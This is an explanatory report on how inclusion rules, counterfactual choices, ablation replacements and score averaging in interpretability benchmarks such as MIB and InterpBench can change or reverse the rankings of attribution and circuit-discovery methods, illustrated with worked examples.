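# How benchmark inclusion criteria shape the rankings of interpretability methods

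## What does a benchmark of interpretability methods measure, and what must its makers choose?

Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine-learning model behaves as it does, by identifying which parts of an input or of the network produce a given output. Researchers have proposed many methods, which often give different explanations of the same behaviour. A benchmark is a fixed collection of cases for comparing these methods. Each case consists of an input, a model's behaviour on that input, and what the benchmark's makers count as the right explanation. The makers score each method on the cases, combine the scores and publish a ranking.

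A benchmark's ranking measures how well each method's output agrees with what the benchmark's makers count as a right answer, on the cases they include. Readers usually want to know which method to trust on a new model, which is a broader question. How far the ranking helps answer it depends on choices that rarely appear in the final table.

### Four kinds of method

Input attribution methods assign each part of an input a number for how much it influences the output. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted pictures of objects, such as dogs, into photographs of scenes, such as bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A good attribution method should give the dog's pixels high numbers for the object network and much lower ones for the scene network. Some methods compute these numbers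 by removing a patch and measuring how much the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each pixel.

Circuit discovery methods search inside a network for circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researchers who propose it, carries out some behaviour. The best-known example concerns indirect object identification (IOI). If a sentence first puts Nick and John together at a car dealership and then breaks off at "Nick offered a nail to", a language model should continue with "John". *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified circuit for this task, made of attention heads, which move information between words. One head detects that a name occurs twice, another passes this on, and a third raises the scores of all names except the repeated one.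 The original circuit, which researchers worked out by hand in the small language model GPT-2, has 26 heads, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026).

Another family of methods learns features from a model's activations, the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text. On the standard view, a single number in that list often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one thing. One feature might be active on mentions of the colour blue and close to zero elsewhere. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call it a feature for blue only if turning it up or down also pushes the model's output towards or away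 from blue things.

Finally, some tools read activations directly and turn them into words or labels. The logit lens takes the model's last step, which converts activations into scores for the next word, and applies it to an earlier layer. Patchscopes can, for example, copy the activations for "United Kingdom" into a different prompt about largest cities to see whether the model outputs "London". A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations. All of these tools may decode information that the model never uses, a weakness that Barez and colleagues stress. A benchmark that checks whether the decoded information is true therefore tests something different from one that checks whether it affects the output.

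### Where the right answers come from

To score an explanation, a benchmark's makers need a ground-truth cause, meaning an input feature, component or rule that they know produces the behaviour. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of the phrase: whatever generated the labels in the data, and whatever the model relies on, which may be a shortcut unrelated to how the labels arose. Most evaluations are concerned with what the model relies on, which their makers try to determine by construction, by intervention or by asking people.

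Construction means building the cause into the test model. Yang and Kim did this by training one network on object labels and another on scene labels, then checked the result by removing the objects from the images. The object network's accuracy fell to about 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes, while the scene network's accuracy did not fall. They needed this check because a design can make a feature useful for a task but can't guarantee that the network uses it. Even with the check, they know only that the objects matter more to the object network than to the scene network, not how much they matter to either.

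InterpBench is the corresponding resource for circuits, a collection of 86 small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) with known circuits. Gupta and colleagues start from an algorithm and assign its steps to particular components of the network. During training they swap activations between inputs. They penalize the network if a swap inside the circuit does not change the output as the algorithm implies it should, or if a swap outside the circuit changes the output.

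These models are tiny and perform one task each. Components outside the circuit can still add a constant to the output. Swapping never reveals this, but when the team set such components to zero, some of them mattered. The gradients are very small, possibly because training continued until the models passed every swap test.

That last oddity complicates the comparison between two discovery methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing. They performed about equally well in earlier work on mostly hand-found circuits, but ACDC did clearly better on 16 InterpBench models (p ≈ 0.0004). Part of that gap may come from the test models, because subnetwork probing follows gradients whereas ACDC works by intervening. Reliance on gradients can't fully explain the gap, though, since a method that averages gradients over several steps did as well as ACDC.

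The second route is to take an ordinary model and measure causes by intervention, usually by ablation, which means replacing a component's signal and observing what changes. The replacement can be zero, an average over many inputs, or the signal from another input, and these can give different results. Zeros may put the network into a state that no real input produces. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe the same problem with removing input features, where the replacement values can create artefacts. If the behaviour doesn't change after an ablation, the component may not contribute to it, or another pathway may have compensated.

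The remaining answer keys come from people. Circuits that researchers found by hand have often served this purpose, but Gupta and colleagues point out that these circuits don't fully reproduce the model's behaviour, so nobody can be sure they are the true ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that expert explanations can also be subjective or incomplete. A method that finds a component the experts missed would be scored lower for it. *DECODE* (2026) notes that SAE features have no ground-truth explanations at all, so evaluators have to use substitute scores.

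### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The running example in this report is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025). It relies mainly on intervention, and researchers still use it to compare new methods, as in *Slaying the Hydra* (2026).

MIB has two tracks. The circuit track scores methods that find the components and connections behind a behaviour. The causal-variable track scores methods that find where a model stores a particular intermediate quantity. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25, and a method proposes that certain features store the carried 1. The evaluators overwrite those features with the values they take when the model adds 30 and 47, where nothing carries. If the method is right, the answer should drop from 42 to 32.

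Both tracks use four tasks: IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions. The causal-variable track adds RAVEL, a task on facts about cities. The test models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, GPT-2 Small, and a small model that the team trained using InterpBench's method to contain a known IOI circuit. Developers can tune their methods on public data. For the official ranking, they upload their circuits or features, and the organisers score them on a private test set. For IOI, that set contains names and objects absent from the public training and test data.

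The circuit track rests on one ratio, called faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the margin of one answer over another, measured in logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. In the example, it is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Nick". $N$ is the full network, $C$ is the network with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the empty network, with everything ablated. The denominator is the difference between the full network's margin and the empty network's, and the numerator is the part of that difference that the circuit recovers. If the margins are 4 for the full network, 3 for the circuit and 0 for the empty network, faithfulness is 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit omits components that reduce the right answer's margin.

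### One case on its way to the table

The sentence about Nick and John is a real MIB case, and its route to the leaderboard passes through six kinds of choice.

A benchmark's makers must first choose its tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose IOI and arithmetic because earlier work had studied them heavily, and the two question-answering tasks because they were less studied.

Then comes inclusion. The team generated 40,000 IOI sentences from 43 templates and lists of names, objects and places. Every name had to be a single token, the unit in which a model reads text, for all the test models. "Nick" qualifies. A rarer name that even one model splits in two does not, and no sentence with that name reaches any model. This is an inclusion rule, meaning any rule, stated or silent, that decides which cases, tasks, models or runs count towards a score. (The causal-variable track has a further one,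 which drops cases that the model gets wrong.)

The makers must also choose a frame, the setting in which they pose the case. In the circuit track, each sentence is paired with a counterfactual input, a changed version that supplies the replacement signals. Here the only change is that a third person, Bob, offers the nail instead of Nick. Neither Nick nor John now appears twice, so components outside the circuit still carry information about the car dealership and the nail, and the circuit has to supply only the information about which name was repeated. MIB lists eight counterfactuals for this sentence, including one that replaces Nick and John with Max and Fred, which would require the circuit to supply more.

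An inclusion rule also applies to the choice of test model. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which describes a community competition on MIB, reports results only for pairs of model and task with at least 75% accuracy. Whether a pair qualifies can depend on how accuracy is measured. Llama-3.1 completes 71% of the IOI sentences correctly when it generates freely, and 100% when the evaluators compare only the listed answers. The results include this pair, so the evaluators presumably applied the threshold to the second figure.

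A benchmark's makers must also choose a metric. The evaluators compute faithfulness for circuits of increasing size, starting at 0.1% of the network's connections, and condense the resulting curve into one number. MIB offers two ways to do this, one for circuits that help performance and one for circuits that match the full model.

Finally, a benchmark's makers must choose how to average the scores. The main results for the four language models have eleven columns, one for each admitted pair of model and task. IOI fills four of them, since all four models qualify. Multiple choice fills three, each based on 50 private test cases, while the ARC Easy columns are based on 1,188. A plain average gives every column the same weight. The leaderboard also shows a second average, which first converts each score to a value between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function, the sigmoid, so that no single column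 dominates. The two averages can rank methods differently. For example, if one method scores 3.2 and 0.5 on two columns and another scores 1.6 on both, where higher is better, the first has the higher plain average, 1.85 to 1.60, but the lower sigmoid average, 0.79 to 0.83.

### Comparing two rankings

A rank correlation expresses in one number, from −1 to 1, how far two rankings agree. Kendall's tau goes through every pair of methods, subtracts the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently from the number they order alike, and divides by the number of pairs. Spearman's rho uses the distance $d$ that each method moves; for four methods without ties it equals $1 - \sum d^2/10$. Suppose one benchmark ranks four methods A, B, C, D, and a second benchmark gives one of these orders:

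| Second ranking | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 1 | 1 | A |
| B, A, C, D | 0.8 | 0.67 | B |
| A, B, D, C | 0.8 | 0.67 | A |
| D, A, B, C | −0.2 | 0 | D |
| D, C, B, A | −1 | −1 | D |

The second and third rows have the same coefficients, but only one of them has a new winner. The correlation can therefore be high even when the method in first place, the place most readers look at, has changed. The coefficients are also coarse with only four methods. Four of the 24 possible orders give a rho of 0.8 or more, so a random order has a one in six chance of doing so.

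Almost any change to a benchmark changes the scores. Harder cases may lower all of them, but if every method loses the same amount, the ranking stays the same. In a ranking reversal, method A beats method B under one choice and loses to it under another. This happens only if the change improves B's score relative to A's by more than A's original lead. When does a choice change the order of the methods and not only their scores?

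## Can leaving out cases reverse a ranking?

Of all these choices, leaving out cases is the easiest to analyse, because most benchmark scores are averages over cases. Suppose a benchmark contains two kinds of case, and the first kind makes up a share $w$ of the total. Method A averages $a_1$ on the first kind and $a_2$ on the second, and method B averages $b_1$ and $b_2$. A's overall score is $w a_1 + (1-w) a_2$, so its lead over B is

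$$L = w\,d_1 + (1-w)\,d_2, \qquad d_1 = a_1 - b_1, \quad d_2 = a_2 - b_2.$$

The methods tie when $L = 0$, which happens at the share

$$w^* = \frac{d_2}{d_2 - d_1}.$$

This share lies between 0 and 1 only if $d_1$ and $d_2$ have opposite signs, meaning that A does better on one kind of case and B on the other. If A leads on both kinds, it leads in every mix of them. Dropping the first kind sets $w$ to zero and leaves A with a lead of $d_2$. This can reverse the ranking only if the methods rank differently on the dropped cases than on the kept ones, and the dropped cases made up more than $w^*$ of the benchmark. If they made up less, the full benchmark would already rank the methods as the kept cases do. The same holds for a benchmark with many kinds of case, if $d_1$ is A's lead on all the dropped cases and $d_2$ is its lead on all the kept ones.

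A reader who sees only the published ranking doesn't know $d_1$, but can still work out what share of the cases would have to be dropped for a lead to be reversible. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and A leads B by $g$ on the kept cases. At worst, B beats A by a full point on every dropped case, and A's lead over all the cases is $(1-w)g - w$. This is negative only if $w$ exceeds $g/(1+g)$. A lead of 0.05 therefore can't be reversed if the makers dropped less than about 4.8% of the cases. If they dropped half, any lead short of a full point could be an effect of the exclusion.

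### An example with two methods

Suppose method S names one cause in every case and is always right, while method D always names five. F1, a common score for such methods, combines precision (the share of named causes that are true) with recall (the share of true causes that are named). If a method names $n$ causes, $h$ of them are true, and the case has $s$ true causes in total, then F1 is $2h/(n+s)$.

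In a case with one true cause, S scores 1.00. D names five causes, including the true one, and scores 2/6, or 0.33. In a case with five true causes, S finds one and scores 0.33, while D finds four and scores 8/10, or 0.80.

| Cases in the benchmark | S | D | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One true cause only | 1.00 | 0.33 | S |
| Half of each kind | 0.67 | 0.57 | S |
| Five true causes only | 0.33 | 0.80 | D |

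S leads by 0.67 on the one-cause cases and trails by 0.47 on the others, so the two tie when 0.47/(0.47 + 0.67), or about 41%, of the cases have one cause. The share is higher in the equal mix, so S ranks first. Once the makers drop the one-cause cases, D ranks first. S is better for a user who needs to rely on every cause it names, and D is better for one who must not miss many causes.

The ranking also depends on how many true causes a case must have to be included. With two true causes, S leads by 0.67 to 0.57 even if D finds both. With three, D leads by 0.75 to 0.50 if it finds them all. A rule that requires at least two causes would therefore keep some cases that favour S, which a rule that requires three would exclude.

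No published benchmark appears to have gradually raised the minimum number of causes a case must have and reported the ranking at each step. It is arithmetically possible for such a rule to reverse a ranking, but nobody has measured how often this happens. The closest measurements compare cases with one cause to cases with two, or cases with at least one cause to cases with none.

### Why makers drop cases with few causes

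Benchmark makers who drop cases with few true causes usually have a technical reason, because common metrics work poorly on those cases. Precision at $k$, for example, is the share of a method's $k$ highest-ranked features that are true causes. If a case has $s$ true causes and $s$ is smaller than $k$, the score can't exceed $s/k$. With $k = 5$ and one true cause, a ranking scores 0.2 whether it puts the true cause first or fifth. Such cases lower every method's average and barely separate good methods from mediocre ones.

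Dropping them solves that problem, but so does setting $k$ to the number of true causes in each case. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) did this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*. They inserted made-up tokens into texts and trained classifiers in which those tokens decided the label. They used $k = 1$ for a rule in which a single token was enough. They used $k = 2$ for two other rules, one in which a token counted only if a second was also present, and one in which the order of two tokens decided the label. To check that the classifiers relied on the tokens, they measured accuracy on texts that all contained the tokens, with labels set by the rule. Accuracy was close to 100%, while classifiers without this training did no better than chance.

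In their tables, one ranking reverses when two tokens decide the label instead of one. They used BERT, a language model, to classify sentences from film reviews in the SST2 dataset. They compared integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, with a simpler method that multiplies one gradient by the input. With padding tokens as the blank input, integrated gradients scored 0.79 against the simpler method's 0.29 when one token decided the label. It scored lower than the simpler method under both two-token rules, with 0.27 against 0.58 and 0.14 against 0.31.

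However, the number of causes is probably not the explanation. The type of rule also changed, each rule had its own trained model, and every figure comes from a single run. The pattern was reversed on the other two datasets, where the simpler method led with one token and integrated gradients led under one of the two-token rules. First place on SST2 also stayed with the length of the gradient, an even simpler method, which scored at least 0.99 under all three rules.

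AUROC, another common metric, is undefined when a case has no true cause, because it is the probability that a randomly chosen true cause gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other feature. F1 is also undefined (0/0) on such a case if a method correctly names nothing. A method that names any cause gets an F1 of zero, whether it names one false cause or five, so S and D would tie even though D makes five times as many false claims.

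Scores on one-cause cases are also noisy. Suppose a method finds each true cause with a probability of one half, independently of the others, and $k$ equals the number of causes. Its score on a one-cause case is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. On a five-cause case, the standard deviation is 0.22. For a benchmark of 100 five-cause cases, the standard error of the average is about 0.022. Adding 100 one-cause cases raises it to about 0.027, even though the benchmark doubles in size. Dropping the one-cause cases therefore makes the average a little steadier, but the average then covers a narrower set of problems.

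### What the missing cases would have tested

False positives show up in cases with few causes. In the example, D names four false causes in every one-cause case and only one in a five-cause case. If only cases with many causes remain, a method that names many causes will rarely be wrong. Cases with no cause test for false positives most directly, because anything a method singles out there is a mistake.

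The benchmark in *B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) contains 50,000 real molecules and seven yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a molecule contains a boron atom. If it does, that atom is the ground-truth cause. The benchmark also includes molecules without boron, in which no atom matters more than any other. It uses AUROC to score methods on the first group. On the second group, a method scores 1 if none of the values it assigns to the atoms is a statistical outlier, and 0 otherwise. None of the six earlier benchmarks in the paper's comparison can score molecules of the second group.

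The test model is a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring atoms. To check that it relies on the intended atoms, the team replaced them with carbon. On the boron task its F1 score fell from nearly 100% to zero. They then averaged each explanation method's scores over the seven tasks:

| Method | Molecules with a cause | Molecules without one |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 0.87 | 0.41 |
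| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Deconvolution | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| PGMExplainer | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 |

Guided Backprop comes first where a cause exists and falls far behind PGMExplainer where none does. Across the 14 methods that assign numbers to atoms, Spearman's rho between the two sets of scores is about −0.12, so a method's place in one ranking barely predicts its place in the other. When methods score the bonds between atoms instead, PGExplainer is the best where a cause exists (0.72) and the worst where none does (0.02). Proszewska and colleagues explain that gradients remain uneven even when no atom is relevant, so methods that rely on them still highlight something.

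Guided Backprop leads by 0.11 on molecules with a cause and trails by 0.57 on those without. By the tie formula, it would come first in a plain average over molecules only if more than about 84% of them had a cause. About 2% do in the boron task, and nearly 99% do in a ring-counting task. This calculation treats the two columns as being on the same scale, which they aren't, and assumes that the averages hold in every task. The 0.11 lead is also not large compared with the reported uncertainties of 0.09 and 0.18, while the 0.57 gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

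A benchmark made only of molecules without a cause would be just as lopsided. A method that gives every atom the same number would score a perfect 1 on it, but 0.5, no better than guessing, on molecules with a cause. The team therefore reports the two groups separately.

### Selecting by size and telling methods the answer's length

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study whether the worse of two circuits can score higher on faithfulness. For part of that work, they use InterpBench's small models and keep only the ten largest circuits that pass a conversion check, a rule that resembles a minimum number of causes. They convert the circuits because InterpBench lists components, while their evaluation uses connections. A converted circuit must give the same outputs as the original, and they leave out an IOI circuit because they could not confirm this.

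The ranking of circuits by size depends on which connections are counted. To preserve what a component does, Geng and colleagues have to keep all its outgoing connections, which expands one circuit from 30 listed connections to 587. This can also reverse the order of two circuits, as when one with 9 listed connections grows to 110 and one with 10 grows only to 72.

Large circuits suit the experiment, which swaps up to 75% of a circuit's connections for others. The rule is also less risky here than in an open contest between methods, because the experiment only compares circuits of equal size. If a method must name exactly as many components as the true circuit has, then $n = s$, and precision, recall and F1 all equal $h/s$, so a method can't gain or lose by naming too many. The study also includes four circuits that other researchers found in ordinary language models. One of these circuits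 has only eight attention heads, so small circuits are not entirely absent.

Bastings and colleagues give methods the same help when they set $k$ to the number of true tokens. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) also does this in tests on artificial tables, where each method may select up to the true number of features. This is fair to all the methods and removes the cap on precision, but it also tells them how many causes there are, which is the question on which S and D differ. Someone who applies a method to a new model has to answer that question without help.

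### Undefined scores

Benchmark makers can also exclude cases after running the methods, if a metric returns no value. Eisenberg and colleagues do this when they test their own method, which predicts from tables and reports how much each column contributed. They compare its explanations with those of nine other methods on 500 predictions from ten datasets. For one metric, they replace the most important features with their averages, one after another, and measure the rank correlation between the number replaced and the fall in the predicted class's probability. This correlation is undefined if the probability never changes. They exclude undefined values instead of setting them to zero, which leaves 422 predictions for this metric and 493 for the others.

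All ten methods are scored on the same 422 predictions, and the other 78 are left out. The selector REAL-X comes first with 0.534, and the team's own method comes second with 0.470. To overtake REAL-X, the team's method would have to lead it by about 0.35 on average over the missing 78, on a scale from −1 to 1, which seems unlikely. Second place is less secure, because the next method, INVASE, is only 0.012 behind and would need an average lead of about 0.065 on the missing cases. The results on those cases would depend on the value given to an undefined score.

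The same paper follows a different convention on the artificial tables, where an explanation that selects no features gets an F1 of zero and stays in the average. The difference matters when empty explanations are common, as they are for a faster variant of the team's method, which returns only zeros for 73% of the artificial queries and 44% of the real ones.

Excluding cases can also hide a method's advantage. The full method adds a correction for each query to a rule shared across the dataset. It gives a non-empty explanation for every query, while a stripped-down version without the shared rule gives one for only 68% of queries. Yet a paired comparison on the deletion metric found no clear difference between the two. According to Eisenberg and colleagues, the full version's main advantage on these datasets is that it always gives an explanation, which an average that skips undefined values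 can't reflect.

### A filter that checks the cause

A filter can also change the number of causes per case even if its criteria don't refer to that number. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for showing which part of an X-ray led a model to its answer, using models that take both images and text. The X-rays come from three collections in which experts had already drawn boxes around the findings. The team asks each model whether there is evidence of a given finding. A case stays in only if the model answers correctly, changes its answer when an image editor removes the finding from the boxes, and keeps its answer when the editor alters the rest of the image.

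Six models each answered 6,170 questions, for a total of 37,020 model-question pairs. When the models answered without reasoning first, only 1,880 pairs, or about 5%, met the inclusion criteria. The rate ranged from roughly 1.5% to 20% for individual models and collections.

The filter is reasonable because a model can answer correctly for reasons unrelated to the box. Gemma3-4B correctly answered 85% of the questions from the ImaGenome collection, but only 3% of those questions passed all the checks. Without the filter, methods that accurately identify the model's reasons would lose points for disagreeing with the experts.

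But the filter also changes the mix of cases. In ImaGenome, the share with a single annotated region fell from 37% to 20%, and the share with more than two rose from 28% to 45%. A likely reason is that the editor alters all the boxes for a finding at once, so cases with more regions get larger edits, which are more likely to change the answer.

Leaving out cases could affect the ranking because methods mark areas of different sizes. GradCAM, which relies on gradients, tends to mark large areas, while Occlusion, which blacks out one small patch at a time, marks less. Xiong and colleagues score both by overlap, which is the area shared by the method's region and the experts' boxes, divided by the total area they cover together. Across the three collections, GradCAM scores higher than Occlusion on ImaGenome (34% to 22%), lower on VinDR-CXR (9% to 14%), and almost the same on PadChest-GR.

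Box size probably explains much of this. One method in the comparison marks nearly the whole image, so its precision is roughly the share of the image that the boxes cover, which is 39% on ImaGenome, 23% on PadChest-GR and 8% on VinDR-CXR. GradCAM does best where the true region is large, just as D does best where there are many causes. In a mix of ImaGenome and VinDR-CXR, the two methods would tie when about 29% of cases came from ImaGenome.

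The order also changes within ImaGenome. On the 767 cases that involve the lungs, GradCAM leads Occlusion by 29% to 24%, but on the 35 that involve the outline of the heart it trails by 23% to 39%. (These figures apparently come from a different run, since 29% on 767 of the 804 cases is too low to fit GradCAM's overall 34%.)

The team reports results on the discarded cases only for its own method, MedFocus, so we don't know whether the filter reversed the ranking of any two methods. MedFocus has the best overlap in all three collections, so it would rank first however the collections were weighted. But it could still lose first place if the discarded cases, about 95% of the original pairs, were included.

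The filter also removes particular kinds of mechanism. Xiong and colleagues mention cues that no box captures, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest. A model with a backup cue may also be filtered out, because its answer need not change when the annotated finding is removed. Every question in the benchmark concerns a finding that experts had marked, so the right answer is always yes, and the benchmark would not reveal whether a method raises false alarms on clear images.

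### Keeping only what the model gets right

The first of those three checks, for correct answers, is often used on its own. Mueller and colleagues apply it to both the original input and the counterfactuals in MIB's causal-variable track. The track tests whether a model follows a proposed algorithm that always gives the right answer, so a model that answers 41 to 17 + 25 has departed from the algorithm before anyone intervenes. Xiong and colleagues give a similar reason for their check. When an answer is wrong, nobody can reliably say which part of the image a good explanation should point to.

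How much the filter removes depends on the model. When generating freely, Llama-3.1 8B gets 96% of MIB's additions right and Gemma-2 2B gets 65%. If errors on the two inputs of a pair were independent, the filter would keep about 92% of Llama's pairs and 42% of Gemma's. Both results would be labeled arithmetic, but Gemma's would cover only the minority of pairs for which it answers both sums correctly.

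The filter hides the mechanisms behind mistakes, which can make a wrong explanation look right. For example, a model that adds the tens and the units separately and never carries would answer 12 + 25 correctly with 37, but would answer 17 + 25 with 32. The filter keeps the first sum and drops the second. The model's answers differ from those of proper addition only on the dropped sums, so the explanation that it does full addition would pass any test based on its answers to the rest.

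Geng and colleagues do the opposite in most of their tasks. They measure how often a circuit gives the same answer as the full model on new prompts, counting the model's mistakes as much as its correct answers, because they think a circuit should reproduce whatever the model does. Under this rule, a circuit for the model that never carries would have to answer 32. The exception is a task in which the model completes a year that must be later than a given one. There, any later year counts as correct, so a circuit can score well without matching the model's choice.

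Keeping the model's mistakes in a benchmark doesn't guarantee that they affect the score much. If a model is right 99% of the time, a circuit that reproduces none of its errors can still agree with it on 99% of prompts. Some mistakes are also near-ties between two answers, which a slight disturbance from ablation can flip, so agreement on those prompts is partly luck. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can also match a model's outputs without containing the mechanism that produced them.

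Proszewska and colleagues measured the effect of the correct-answers filter by scoring the same methods on all molecules and then only on those the network classified correctly. The scores differed by at most 0.06, except that deconvolution scored 0.26 higher after the filter on molecules with patterns that cause false alarms in drug screening. The filter can hardly explain that whole increase, because an average of scores between 0 and 1 can't move by more than the share of cases dropped, and the network's reported F1 scores imply that it misses at most about a fifth of the molecules with these patterns.

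The other differences are small partly because the network is rarely wrong, so the filter drops few cases. The result therefore can't be generalized to models that often make mistakes, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which got 83% of the PadChest-GR questions wrong when it answered directly.

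## How much depends on how each case is posed?

Two benchmarks can include the same sentences and the same model and still rank methods differently, because their makers also choose how to pose each case. For text, they choose the wording around the names, the counterfactual input and the signals that replace ablated components. For images, they choose how to hide a region and which regions to hide first. If the images come from a game or a video, they also choose when to stop it.

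### The contrasting name

In MIB's sentence about Nick and John, faithfulness depends on how far "John" scores above another name. If the other name is "Nick", the circuit has to identify which name occurs twice. If it is a name from outside the sentence, such as "Max", the circuit only has to score a name that appears in the sentence above one that doesn't. Mueller and colleagues point out that a counterfactual with a random name turns IOI into this second task.

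This could reverse a ranking. Suppose, for example, that the logits of all three names start at zero, component X adds 3 to the logits of both names in the sentence, and component Y subtracts 2 from the logit of the repeated name.

| Circuit | John minus Nick | John minus Max |
|---|---|---|
| X and Y (full network) | 2 | 3 |
| X only | 0 | 3 |
| Y only | 2 | 0 |

A method that finds only Y gets a faithfulness of 1 with the first contrast and 0 with the second, and a method that finds only X gets the opposite scores. Neither method is wrong about the network, since each has found the component that matters for one of the two contrasts.

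In 2024, before MIB, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders argued in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that faithfulness scores depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. Mueller and colleagues cite that paper when they write that the counterfactual largely defines the task. They therefore pair each MIB input with fixed counterfactuals to test all methods on the same task. This makes the comparison fair, but the ranking applies only to the counterfactuals they chose.

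The choice of counterfactual sometimes matters less. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compares four kinds, including masked and shuffled inputs, in studying how the protein model ESM-3 detects repeated sequences. It tested circuits found with one kind on the others, and the choice affected how compact the circuits were more than which mechanism they captured. Compactness can still affect a ranking. MIB combines faithfulness over circuits of increasing size, so a counterfactual that spreads the same mechanism over more connections can lower the scores, possibly more for some methods than for others.

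The prompt template can matter in the same way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for each IOI prompt in three language models. The circuits fell into families that followed the templates. Some templates change the order of the names, which arguably changes the task as well as the wording. A benchmark that uses one template may therefore reward a method for finding a circuit that handles only that template.

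### What replaces the missing signals

Evaluators can replace an ablated component's signal with zero, an average, the signal from another input (called resampling), or a constant chosen to minimize the model's loss. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model.

The replacement also affects the components that remain in the circuit, because they still receive signals from outside it. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. They tested whether it can give the worse of two equal-sized circuits a better faithfulness score. They used four circuits found by hand and ten from InterpBench. For most of these, they made about 180 variants by swapping some of the circuit's parts for parts outside it.

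Each circuit received two scores. The first, faithfulness, is based on how little the circuit's output probabilities differ from the full model's on 100 prompts, as measured by KL divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. The second, Q, is in most tasks the share of answers that match the full model's on another 100 prompts. For Q, the replacement signals always come from other prompts, with three different replacements for each test prompt. A pair of circuits counts as misranked if the one that scores better on faithfulness has the lower Q.

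The table shows the share of misranked pairs among variants of the four circuits found by hand. Greater-Than is the year-completion task, and in Docstring the model completes the documentation of a Python function.

| Task | Signals from other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

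On Greater-Than, replacing signals with zeros ranks pairs of circuits slightly less accurately than chance, and the circuits that faithfulness wrongly prefers score on average 25.5 points lower on Q. But zeros aren't always the worst choice, since replacing signals with averages misranks more pairs on IOI. The metric also matters. When faithfulness compares the logits of the two names, as it does in MIB, using zeros misranks 79% of the IOI pairs, while using signals from other prompts misranks only 3%.

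### Circuits that methods find

Swapping parts at random may produce circuits that no method would propose, so Geng and colleagues also ran four discovery methods 30 times per task, varying the prompts and random seeds, and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP estimates their effects from gradients, EAP-IG averages gradients over several steps, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. With signals from other prompts, faithfulness misranked from 13.2% (Edge-SP) to 24.4% (EAP-IG) of circuit pairs on the four language-model tasks.

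These rates overstate the problem, because most of the misrankings involved small differences in Q. The median loss on Q among the misranked pairs was 0.67 points, and the loss was five points or more in only 36 of 959 pairs. Where each prompt has one scored answer, Q is based on 300 answers, so 0.67 points is a difference of two answers. Even if all 300 answers were independent, a circuit that is right 98% of the time would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. So it is unclear which circuit is better in many of these pairs.

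The rates also don't measure how methods compare with each other. If faithfulness misorders individual runs at random, the errors may largely cancel when a benchmark averages over many runs. They don't cancel if the replacement signal shifts every run in the same direction. That seems to have happened when Geng and colleagues compared ACDC's circuits with the hand-found ones. On IOI, faithfulness misranked all 30 ACDC circuits against the hand-found circuit when the replacement signals were averages, but none when they were zeros or signals from other prompts. On Greater-Than, it misranked all 30 with zeros and none with the other two replacements. The circuits, prompts and metric stayed the same within each task, so changing the replacement signal would have changed whether ACDC or the human researchers won a benchmark comparing them. ACDC's circuits were worse on Q in both tasks, by four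 points on IOI but only about one on Greater-Than.

### Is Q a fair judge?

Q itself relies on resampling, so this comparison favors faithfulness measured with signals from other prompts. If Geng and colleagues had measured Q with zeros, faithfulness measured with zeros would probably have looked better. The rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than therefore shows that the two replacements produce very different circuit rankings, but it doesn't show by itself which ranking is right.

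The evidence offered for Q is that circuits already considered good score well on it. The ten InterpBench circuits score between 97% and 100%, and the hand-found IOI circuit scores 99%. Scores generally fall as more of a circuit is swapped out, and the average is 48% when 75% of the IOI circuit is swapped.

The InterpBench evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because Gupta and colleagues trained those models to pass swap tests, so the built-in circuits are correct by a standard close to Q's own. Among the hand-found circuits, the Docstring circuit matches the model's answers only 34% of the time, below the average for three of the four discovery methods, so either the circuit is poor or Q measures it badly.

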